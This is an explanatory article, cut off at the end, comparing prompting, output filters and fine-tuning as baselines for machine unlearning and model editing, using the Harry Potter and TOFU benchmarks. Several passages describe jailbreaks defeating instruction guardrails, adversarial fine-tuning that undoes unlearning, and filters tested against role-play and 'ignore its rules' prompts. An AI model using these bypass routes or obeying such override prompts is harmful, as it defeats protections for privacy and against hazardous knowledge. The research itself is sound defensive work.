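# Prompting, refusal training and plain fine-tuning as baselines for machine unlearning and model editing

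## What unlearning and editing try to do, and what they are compared with

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge, such as one person's private details or expert biology that could help someone build a weapon. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the attempt to change single facts in a model, such as who holds an office. Developers want both because they often learn what a model should not contain, or has wrong, only after an expensive training run. Researchers have designed many specialized methods for these two jobs, but there are also much simpler methods. A developer can instruct the model to act ignorant, block answers on the topic, train the model to decline, or train it on the corrected fact in the ordinary way. Simple methods like these serve as baselines, which a specialized method has to beat to justify its extra complexity.

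In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried short instructions and simple filters on three popular unlearning tests and got results comparable to those of methods that fine-tune the model. They do not claim that an instruction solves unlearning, but they recommend that researchers try these simpler methods first and that the field find measures that can distinguish them from fine-tuning.

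A language model is a long calculation that turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The calculation uses numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training sets through repeated small adjustments that make the training text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, so it also changes the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every user's message. It does not change the weights and affects the model's output only while it is present.

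What a model has learned is stored in its weights, but not in a place that can be looked up. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting information from a model is not like deleting a record from a database. This difference causes most of the difficulty in both unlearning and editing.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

The early motive for unlearning was legal. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers interpret that right as covering models trained on the data, although lawyers still dispute this. Developers don't want to discard a whole model because one person requests erasure, so researchers looked for a way to remove only that person's contribution.

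The standard definition splits the full training set $D$ into a forget set $S_F$, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $S_R$, which is everything else. Unlearning succeeds if the treated model behaves like the retrained model, which is what a developer would get by training from the start on $S_R$ alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict version. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Exact unlearning must therefore produce the same probability distribution over models as retraining would. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a set tolerance, using a stated measure of distance that may compare either weights or behavior.

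A model can meet this definition and still reproduce facts from the data it was meant to unlearn. If the retain set contains the same fact from another source, the retrained model will give the right answer, and so should the unlearned one. Bogen and colleagues point out that generalization can have a similar effect. A developer can remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, retrain, and still have a model that can draw something very like Spiderman. The definition can also require more than a developer wants. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became better at mathematics by training on worked solutions its makers had no right to use. If the retrained model would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too.

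Two practical problems remain. The first is that retraining a large model for each request takes too much compute to be feasible. Some methods reduce the compute by splitting the data into parts and training on each separately, so that only the affected part needs redoing. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that these methods don't help with a model that has already been trained in the usual way. The second problem is knowing what belongs in the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, observe that a request to remove a fact or an ability may concern something the model learned from records that nobody can list. It is also unclear which related facts should go, and the training data cannot settle this. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that should lose "Paris is the capital of France" should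 also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. In practice, tests on language models use one set of texts or questions to represent the unwanted topic (the forget set) and another to represent everything else (the retain set).

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The most basic way to unlearn by changing weights is to run training backwards. Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a question with a known answer, the loss is the average, over the tokens of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each. A confident correct answer has a loss near zero. Write $L(S, w)$ for the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on a set of examples $S$. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

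$$L_{\text{GA}}(w) = -L(S_F, w).$$

Gradient ascent is meant to undo the gradient descent steps that taught the model this material, but it usually ruins the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their runs, the model's utility (its performance on other tasks) quickly dropped to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model on the forget set improved briefly and then dropped too, and its answers turned to gibberish.

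Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training the loss cannot fall below zero, because a probability cannot exceed one. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead, and the loss can grow without limit, by about 2.3 each time the probability of the right answer shrinks by a factor of ten. The updates also stay large after an example is forgotten. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the update to the weights for the correct label is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model still gives that label. Updates therefore shrink as $p$ nears one in ordinary training, but grow as $p$ falls in gradient ascent. When $p$ is 0.01, the example is forgotten for practical purposes, yet the update is at 99% of its full strength and keeps changing weights that the model needs for other things. Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference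 optimization (NPO), scales the update down as an example's probability falls.

A collapsed model can also appear to have unlearned successfully. *LLM Persona Unlearning*, a 2026 paper on making models lose a trained-in manner of speaking, applied gradient ascent to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with an impolite persona. The forgetting score reached 73.7, against 8.5 for NPO, but it covered only 19 of 250 answers because the rest were too broken to judge.

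Gradient difference is the obvious repair. It adds a second term, ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w).$$

The first term makes the forget set's answers less likely, while the second, the retain term, keeps the other answers likely. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, drew one random retain example for every forget example, so that computation would grow only with the size of the forget set. The retain term helped, but their models still began to produce gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set, even with methods that used retain data. When they used gradient difference to remove a twentieth of the fictitious authors from a Llama-2-7B model, scores on the remaining fictitious authors fell sharply, scores on real authors fell less, and scores on general knowledge hardly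 changed. Knowledge close to the target is damaged most, presumably because the model uses many of the same weights for both. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the failures of ascent-based methods to this kind of dependence between the forget and retain sets.

Many later methods keep the same structure, which Xu and colleagues write as a weighted sum of a forget loss, a retain loss and an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

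### What counts as a successful edit

Editing has a clearer target, because someone supplies the new answer. Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit changes $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, keeping the subject and relation but replacing the object. The best-known example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME. The subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is located in the city of", and the edit replaces Seattle with Paris. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model cannot have already learned the answer that counts as correct after the edit.

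Three prompts would be enough to score this edit roughly. The edited model should complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", answer "Paris" when asked where a tourist would go to see the Space Needle, and answer "San Francisco" when asked which city the Golden Gate Bridge is in.

- **Reliability** is success on the edit's own prompt.
- **Generalization** is success on rephrased prompts.
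- **Locality** is the absence of change on unrelated facts.

A model that answers Paris, Seattle, San Francisco has learned little more than a string of words, while one that answers Paris all three times has learned to say Paris regardless of which of the three questions it is asked. Each score averages these results over many edits, and an editor can do very well on one score while failing another. Deciding which facts count as unrelated takes some judgment. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new president of the United States, which should change the answer about the country's head of government but not the answer about the British prime minister.

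Researchers define locality in two ways, which can give different results. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) counts an answer to an unrelated question as a success if it matches the model's answer before the edit, even if that answer was wrong. In one of their tests, Meng and colleagues counted whether the answer was correct. GPT-2 XL, the model they edited, got only 24.2% of those questions right before the edit, so a score of 24% afterward may not indicate any harm.

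In real use, one model would need many edits over time, which is called sequential editing. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) treats this as the realistic case. Small losses of locality can accumulate over these edits.

An edit is at best a weak form of unlearning. It gives the model a different output to produce, and Xu and colleagues count it as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has checked how much of the old association remains.

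### The simple alternatives

The baselines differ in what they touch. "Guardrail" is the common name for the first two in the table.

| Simple method | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text in front of each query | Trial and error over the wording; extra text to process each time; side effects on unrelated answers |
| Filter | Which queries reach the model, or which answers reach the user | An extra check on each query, often by a second model; harmless questions blocked and harmful ones missed |
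| Refusal training | The weights, through examples of declining | A set of examples and a training run; refusals of harmless questions |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | The weights, through forget-set questions with statements of ignorance as answers | A training run; professed ignorance that spreads to other topics |
| Plain fine-tuning | The weights, through examples of the new fact | A training run; loss of unrelated knowledge |
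| Constrained fine-tuning | The weights, within a limit on how far or where they may move | A limit that somebody has to choose: too loose and damage returns, too tight and the new fact does not take |

A guardrail for a single topic takes very little work compared with a training run. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts took some trial and error, but fine-tuning needs tuning too. A more serious worry is that a guardrail may become slower and less accurate as the list of forbidden topics grows. A filter also has to recognize what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter against Spiderman was probably trained on pictures of Spiderman, so the whole system still contains what its owner wanted removed. Using another company's model as the filter also creates a privacy problem. For example, a hospital that wants its own model to stop revealing patient records can hardly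 send those records out for checking.

The natural baseline for editing is fine-tuning on the new fact. Wang and colleagues give the usual objections, that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and doesn't limit how much the weights change, so the model may overfit to the new fact and lose old ones. Constrained fine-tuning addresses the second objection, and the version that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME caps the change to each weight. This is still ordinary training with one extra rule, so a method that first searches the network for where a fact is stored should outperform it.

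Guardrails and specialized unlearning can also fail in different ways, and which failure is worse depends on the purpose. In experiments by Thaker and colleagues, models unlearned by fine-tuning were more likely to make up answers about the missing topic, while prompted models declined more reliably. Most users would prefer the refusal, but by the strict definition of unlearning, a made-up answer may be the right result. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that never saw the data may well guess, and that an unlearned model should then guess in the same way.

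### Users of an interface and holders of the weights

Whether a guardrail can count as a solution depends on who might want the knowledge back and what they can reach.

Most people use a model through an interface such as a chat page or an API. The developer runs the model and decides what processing happens before text reaches the model and after the model responds. If the aim is to keep users from getting certain information, only the outputs matter, so an instruction or filter that reliably controls them is enough. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) explicitly adopts this aim, which it calls "weak unlearning". The system's scores should match those of a retrained model, but its weights don't have to change.

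Whether an instruction works reliably depends on the user and the interface. Thaker and colleagues assumed an "honest but curious" user, who asks about the forbidden topic directly and doesn't try to trick the model. Real users do try tricks, and a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around a model's restrictions) may defeat an instruction quite easily. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model they cannot download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have used such services to remove safeguards.

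Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so they can also delete a guardrail that is only a piece of text or code. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable in such models. Leaving the filter in place would not help much either, because the user can retrain the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) states that guard models cannot prevent this. Developers also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but no one can withdraw the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month according to Casper and colleagues.

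So a guardrail cannot be a solution for open weights, and specialized unlearning has not been one either. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the effects of the best fine-tuning and unlearning algorithms. Developers of hardened methods often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attack those methods, the best resist for only several hundred steps. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, at least for whole scientific fields. Even with this approach, an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and one model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions on them when the prompt included a relevant text.

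Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning for privacy comes too late once a model's weights are public, because anyone can keep using the old copy. It therefore makes sense only for models whose weights never left the developer, which are the models where a guardrail can compete with it. The argument is good, but it does not cover a developer who unlearns something before the first release, which is the case people care about most for hazardous knowledge.

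### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge that remains in its weights, while removal takes the knowledge out of the weights. Guardrails can only suppress knowledge. Methods that change the weights may also only suppress it, since fine-tuning can teach a model to withhold an answer as easily as to give one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey that ranks methods on a scale from behavioral suppression to true forgetting, puts most gradient-based methods at the suppression end.

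Suppose two models are each asked the same hundred questions on a forbidden topic and answer none of them. One was retrained without ever seeing the material, while the other still has all of it but declines to answer. Their scores are identical, so those hundred answers can't distinguish them. The difference shows only when something changes. Yoon and colleagues list changes that have brought supposedly forgotten content back: a paraphrase, another language, a little further fine-tuning, and even quantization, the routine rounding of weights to save memory.

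Scores based on outputs can also rank the wrong model first. Many papers use ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer, and treat a lower value on the forget set as better forgetting. But a model retrained without the forget set will still guess, and some guesses will share words with the correct answer. A model that refuses everything scores close to zero, so it appears to have forgotten more than the retrained model. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (Makovska and Fletcher, 2026) warns that empty, truncated or endlessly looping answers also lower such scores. A score can also fall while the targeted behaviour remains. In the impolite Llama model, NPO cut one measure of how well the model reproduced the reference answers from 0.219 to 0.042, but the model stayed nearly as impolite as before.

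Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for claims checked against a retrained model or a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment or a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They would also add tests that try to recover the knowledge. They concede that developers often need only to keep the knowledge out of the model's outputs, but they would call that something else. Thaker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has not proved harder to reverse than prompting or filtering, and that most existing benchmarks measure only outputs. On such a benchmark, the one-line instruction is a fair competitor, and a method that only matches it has yet to justify the extra computation. Showing that the method does more than change outputs requires a test that the instruction would fail.

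## Instructions and filters on Harry Potter and fictitious authors

Thaker and colleagues tried a one-line instruction on three benchmarks, one of which is about the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced that benchmark in *Who's Harry Potter?*, where they tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, behave as though it had never been trained on the series. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 GPU-hours Meta had spent training the model.

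### How the fine-tuned model forgot Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich decided against gradient ascent because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the book reads "Hello. My name is Harry", a penalty on "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Where a sentence does depend on the plot, such as "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a penalty on "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer. Eldan and Russinovich instead wanted to replace every token in the books with the one that a model without any knowledge of Harry Potter would have predicted, which they estimated in two ways.

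One method was to train the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model tends to bring up Harry Potter without any cue, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. If a token's score rises during this training, the token is probably specific to the books. The method didn't work well alone, probably because the original model was already nearly certain of many such tokens, so their scores had little room to rise.

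The other method was to swap words. GPT-4 extracted about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books from passages of the text and generated a neutral substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model then took the neutral version as input, and its predictions showed how it would continue a story about unfamiliar characters.

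The full method combines these. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every candidate token a raw score. Write $v_{\text{neutral}}$ for the original model's scores on the neutral text and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ for the reinforced model's scores on the real text. The target scores are

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{neutral}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{neutral}}),$$

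where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $\alpha$ is 5. Suppose the neutral text gives "Ron" a score of 6 and "her" a score of 5, while the reinforced model gives them 9 and 5. The target for "Ron" is then $6 - 5 \times 3 = -9$, the target for "her" stays at 5, and "her" wins. The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. The model reads the real text, with Harry and Hogwarts in it, and learns to predict the winning neutral token at each position.

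GPT-4 wrote 300 test prompts from random passages and graded the model's completions. Most prompts were unfinished sentences that a reader of the series could complete. A completion earned five points if it revealed a name or detail unique to the books, one point if it only had typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't hinted at, and nothing otherwise. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning and to 0.007 after 120. Some knowledge remained, including the insult "Mudblood", and the fine-tuned model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

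### One instruction against fine-tuning

Thaker and colleagues replaced all of this with fixed text in front of each prompt. In it, they told the model that it was an assistant supposed to unlearn the Harry Potter series, that it should answer "as if you never knew about it", and that it should not tell anyone it had unlearned anything. They gave the same text to five models and scored the answers to the same 300 prompts.

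On Llama-2-7B, the instruction halved the familiarity score, while 20 steps of fine-tuning cut it by 86%. Larger models did better with the instruction. Llama-2-13B with the instruction scored lower than the 7B model after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not.

The sample answers suggest why model size helps. The 7B model often seemed to understand the instruction but failed to carry it out. Asked to name the potion that lets a drinker take on another person's appearance, it wrote that it wasn't sure it had ever heard of it, then answered "Polyjuice Potion". GPT-4 usually replied that it had no information. In one of its listed failures, GPT-4 completed a sentence about an owl bringing a boy an invitation to "a school of" with "magic and wizardry", which a model not trained on the books might also guess.

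Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison across sizes is confounded. A 13B model with an instruction differs from a fine-tuned 7B model in both size and method, so the result cannot show that the instruction beats fine-tuning. That would take a fine-tuned 13B model, which they did not test. Model size probably affects the result in both directions, since a larger model follows instructions better but may also have learned more about the books, which leaves more to suppress. They also used one generic instruction for all five models, and a tailored one might have worked better. The results support a narrower conclusion, that instructions work better on more capable models and did worse than fine-tuning on the smallest model tested.

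The score is also questionable. Eldan and Russinovich found that GPT-4 graded inaccurately, and they checked their final model's completions by hand. In the GPT-4 comparison, GPT-4 also graded its own answers.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, separately tested an instruction on the 7B model and got the same ranking: the instruction lowered familiarity, but not as far as fine-tuning did. They also argue that the familiarity score favors the fine-tuned model, because a high score requires words specific to Harry Potter and the fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid those words. When they asked trivia questions instead, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on questions with two options. They did not ask the prompted model these questions, so it is unclear which method would do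 better on them. But the fine-tuned model's large lead in familiarity is weak evidence of how much it had forgotten.

The instruction also had side effects. Thaker and colleagues ran the prompted 7B model on four standard benchmarks unrelated to Harry Potter and compared its accuracy with the published figures for the original and fine-tuned models.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned, 120 steps | With the instruction |
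|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.455 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.189 |

The instruction barely lowered scores on two of the four benchmarks, or even raised them. On HellaSwag, however, the prompted model scored worse than random guessing, which would get about 0.25 because each question has four options. Thaker and colleagues suggest that these models are highly sensitive to how a question is worded, and a strange preamble about unlearning may be enough to disrupt the choice between endings. A developer could avoid most of this loss by adding the instruction only to queries that seem to concern Harry Potter, but that requires a filter.

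Later papers can hide this drawback. In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 400 passages from the first Harry Potter book and measured how far its output then differed from that of the model without this extra training. The gap was 3.66 with no unlearning and 0.49 with an instruction, about the same as for gradient ascent (0.46) and negative preference optimization (0.52). But their table gives the prompted model the same general accuracy as the untouched one, to four decimal places. That would be very unlikely if the instruction had been present, so they probably measured accuracy without it.

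### TOFU and its measures

Harry Potter is an awkward target because nobody can say what a model without the books would be like. The books are quoted and discussed all over the web, so retraining a model without any trace of them is impractical. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to avoid this problem. They used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in total. In an early version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes", "shadows" or "tides" in the title, so for the final version the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance.

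A model first learns all 200 authors through fine-tuning and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). Since the authors don't exist, fine-tuning is the model's only source of information about them. Producing the retrained model also takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining authors.

TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one through a quantity called the truth ratio. For a question $q$, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

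$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in it. The exponent corrects for length, since a long answer has a low total probability even if every token in it is likely. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

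One question in the dataset asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct paraphrase says that her primary literary genre is Historical Fiction, and a wrong answer says Romance instead. Suppose the correct paraphrase has eight tokens and a total probability of 0.00066. Taking the eighth root to correct for length gives 0.40. If the five wrong answers have corrected probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.05, their average is 0.10 and the truth ratio is $0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25$. A ratio this far below 1 means the model gives the correct answer a clearly higher probability than the average wrong answer, after correcting for length. A model with no information about Montenegro might give about 0.20 to every genre, for a ratio of 1.

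**Forget quality** compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test computes the share of questions below each possible value of $R$ for both models and finds the largest difference $D$ between these shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. If it is below 0.05, the two models' ratios differ significantly, and unlearning has failed.

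This measure is much stricter on large forget sets. At the 0.05 level the test rejects when

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of questions put to the two models. Forgetting two authors involves 40 questions, so $D$ has to exceed 0.30. With 20 authors and 400 questions, 0.10 is enough. An unlearned model that differs from the retrained one by 0.2 would pass on the small set and fail badly on the large one.

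**Model utility** measures performance on material the model was not meant to forget. It combines three scores (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio) on three sets of questions (the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts). The nine numbers are combined with a harmonic mean, so one very low number greatly reduces the result. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. Model utility is needed alongside forget quality because a collapsed model may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so pass the forget quality test.

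The specialized methods perform poorly on this benchmark, so they are easy to match. Maini and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning, including training on "I don't know" answers. When the models had to forget two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, and none exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B. With more authors to forget, the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable.

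### Filters on the fictitious authors

Thaker and colleagues found that a one-line instruction, which had at least halved familiarity with Harry Potter, did not change the model's responses on TOFU at all. The model had memorized most of the answers word for word, and fine-tuning on thousands of bare questions and answers may also have trained it to ignore anything else in the prompt.

Results from other teams vary, but most show that instructions are unreliable here. In tests by Deng and colleagues, an instruction cut word overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.99 to 0.59 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.96 to 0.11 on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, but had no such effect on OPT-2.7B. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested in-context unlearning, which puts altered examples from the forget set into the prompt, on newer Llama models. The method scored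 0.07 with a 1B model, 0.01 with a 3B model and 0.00 with an 8B model on a memorization measure where higher is better. So larger models' advantage on Harry Potter did not carry over to facts memorized through fine-tuning.

Filters worked much better. Thaker and colleagues let the model answer, checked the answer, and replaced it with a fixed refusal if it concerned a forbidden author. They compared four ways of checking:

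- GPT-4 received the list of names and answered yes or no to whether the text contained information about any of them.
- Llama-2-7B, without any training on TOFU, answered the same question.
- A classifier head, meaning a single trained layer on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B, sorted the texts into two groups.
- A keyword search looked for the forbidden names.

In the table, "forget" is the share of forget-set questions the system refused, and "retain" is the share of other questions it answered correctly.

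| Filter | 2 authors: forget | retain | 10 authors: forget | retain | 20 authors: forget | retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.995 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.925 | 0.212 |
| Llama-2-7B, classifier head | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Keyword search | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

With ten authors, the untrained Llama refused nearly everything, including about nine in ten of the questions it should have answered, so its otherwise excellent results are misleading. A single trained layer fixed this on one ordinary research GPU, without sending any data to an outside company. GPT-4's good result should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4 wrote the authors' biographies and might be worse at recognizing material it didn't produce.

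The keyword search is the most informative row. A few lines of code with no AI did about as well as GPT-4 because almost every TOFU question names exactly one author, who is either on the list or not. Real requests are usually harder to match, because people share names and a question can identify someone by a job, a relative or a book title. Thaker and colleagues use keyword search to check the benchmark and don't recommend it as an unlearning method. If matching a name solves the task, a high score doesn't show that a method has dealt with what the model knows about the person. They recommend benchmarks whose forget and retain sets depend on each other in less trivial ways. One option would be to ask about a forbidden author without naming them.

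Keyword search also usually leaves the truth ratio undefined. The filter blocks any answer that contains a forbidden name, so the probability of such an answer is zero. Most of the correct paraphrases contain the name, as in "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", which makes the ratio's denominator zero. The wrong answer about Montenegro also contains her name, so the ratio for that question is zero divided by zero. TOFU's main measure of forgetting therefore cannot score a system that reliably withholds the answers. Thaker and colleagues suggest asking the system to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer instead, and estimating a probability from its choices.

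### Does a filtered model have to resemble a retrained one?

A serious objection to all these filters is that they don't make a model behave like a retrained one, which is the goal in TOFU. A retrained model would guess at Montenegro's genre, while a filtered model returns a fixed refusal. Maini and colleagues left in-context methods out of their benchmark on similar grounds, calling them a form of prompt engineering that gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten.

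Deng and colleagues measured the difference on Llama-2-7B with two authors to forget. Forget quality was 0.0005 for an instruction and 0.0002 for an output filter, far below the threshold of 0.05. Word overlap with the correct answers was 0.41 for the retrained model, which guesses, and exactly zero for the filter. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization also failed, but by a smaller margin, with forget qualities of 0.0068 and 0.0030.

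Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail the test, but argue that it is the wrong test for a model behind an interface, because users there never have the retrained model to compare with. They accept that the comparison may be useful for a strict audit, but think it can lead researchers to overlook methods that work well against realistic users.

This reply is convincing if the only aim is to keep the user from learning Montenegro's genre. It is weaker if the request for deletion is itself sensitive. Someone can check whether a person has asked to be forgotten, without needing a retrained model, by asking about that person and about a made-up name and seeing whether only the person's name triggers the fixed refusal. The reply also depends on the interface returning only text. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, Deng and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to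 test whether it had trained on a given text. The untouched model scored −99.8, where zero is ideal. The instruction scored −99.6 and the output filter −99.8, so neither gave meaningful protection. Deng and colleagues warn that this test can be unreliable on news articles, because the texts it compares come from different dates.

GUARD is a guardrail designed to imitate a retrained model. A small classifier checks whether a question concerns the forget set. If it does, the system looks up the closest stored answer, extracts the phrases that reveal the fact, and blocks them while the model writes. The model then makes up an answer, much as a retrained model would. Forget quality rose to 0.165, and word overlap was 0.39, close to the retrained model's 0.41.

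One of their variations casts doubt on forget quality as a measure, though. When they blocked every word of the stored answer instead of only the key phrases, word overlap fell to 0.02, far from the retrained model's, but forget quality was still 0.165. With 40 questions, $D$ can only change in steps of one fortieth, so only a few p-values are possible and quite different systems can get the same one.

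### Forget lists that grow

A real service would receive deletion requests over months or years. Continual unlearning is the problem of handling such a series without harming the model or undoing earlier deletions. Fine-tuning does badly at it. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) applied TOFU's forget requests to Llama-2-7B in three batches. Word overlap on the remaining authors started at 0.973 and fell to 0.002 after the second batch with gradient difference, but was still 0.815 after the third with negative preference optimization.

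The paper's own method is a filter. It uses a sentence embedder, a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The embedder is trained before deployment on pairs that include paraphrases, which should get similar lists, and questions that look alike but differ in meaning, which should get dissimilar ones. To handle a deletion request, the system stores one more list, and it then refuses any question whose list is close enough to a stored one. After the third batch, overlap was 0.043 on the forget set and 0.961 on the remaining authors. On a separate privacy benchmark, the update took 0.04 seconds per batch, compared with three to five and a half minutes for the fine-tuning methods. GUARD also updated quickly but added 25 seconds to each query.

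Averaged over four benchmarks, the filter let through about 7% of the questions it should have refused, and about 10% of its refusals were mistakes. Bae and colleagues say that they have not fully tested jailbreaks, and that a real service might face thousands or millions of requests. They don't report forget quality, because a filter doesn't change the model's probabilities and the truth ratio would be meaningless. Instead they count low word overlap as success, so the refusals that TOFU's original measure penalized now count in the filter's favor.

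*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, May 2026) stores rules instead of requests. It sorts each new forget set into clusters of similar questions, and a language model writes a one-sentence rule describing each cluster. The system keeps the rules and the center of each cluster, and can discard the original data. When a query arrives, the system measures its distance to the nearest center. Distant queries go straight to the model. For the rest, a language model reads the three closest rules and decides whether the query matches any of them. New requests only add rules, so their order doesn't matter, and an operator can reverse a deletion by removing its rules.

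In a run of 20 successive requests, each covering five authors, the refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most 0.02 as the list grew to 400 rules. Wrong refusals on 100 other authors stayed between 2% and 5%. The refusal rate for the requested authors also held up when Pan and Wang added two common jailbreaks to the questions, one asking the model to play an unrestricted character and the other telling it to ignore its rules.

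Pan and Wang also reran two of the filters from Thaker and colleagues with Llama-3-8B, applying them to the question instead of the answer. The table gives refusal rates with 20 authors to forget.

| Filter | Forget set | Remaining authors | Forget set in French | Forget set in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about a list of names | 0.507 | 0.148 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.113 |
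| ICCU | 0.925 | 0.006 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

The simple classifier from 2024 gets a perfect score on the original English questions, beating ICCU. Pan and Wang attribute this score to overfitting, and the translations support them, since the classifier misses about half of the French questions and almost nine in ten of the Russian ones. ICCU still works on the translations because its embedder was trained on many languages. Its rules seem to add less. On questions about hazardous knowledge, distance to the cluster centers alone caught slightly more than the full system, and the rules mainly reduced wrong refusals on a general exam, from 5.0% to 3.1%.

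Neither of these 2026 papers compares its method with keyword search. In the original experiment, searching for 20 names blocked 92% of the forget set and no questions about other authors, about the same as ICCU in English. Names usually stay the same in French, so a search might do well there too, though it would need transliterated names for Russian. On TOFU, these more elaborate filters would therefore help mainly with queries that don't contain the name as written, and the benchmark has very few of those.

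## Training a model to say "I don't know"

A filter protects a model only while its operator keeps it running. "I don't know" fine-tuning puts the refusal into the weights instead. It takes three steps:

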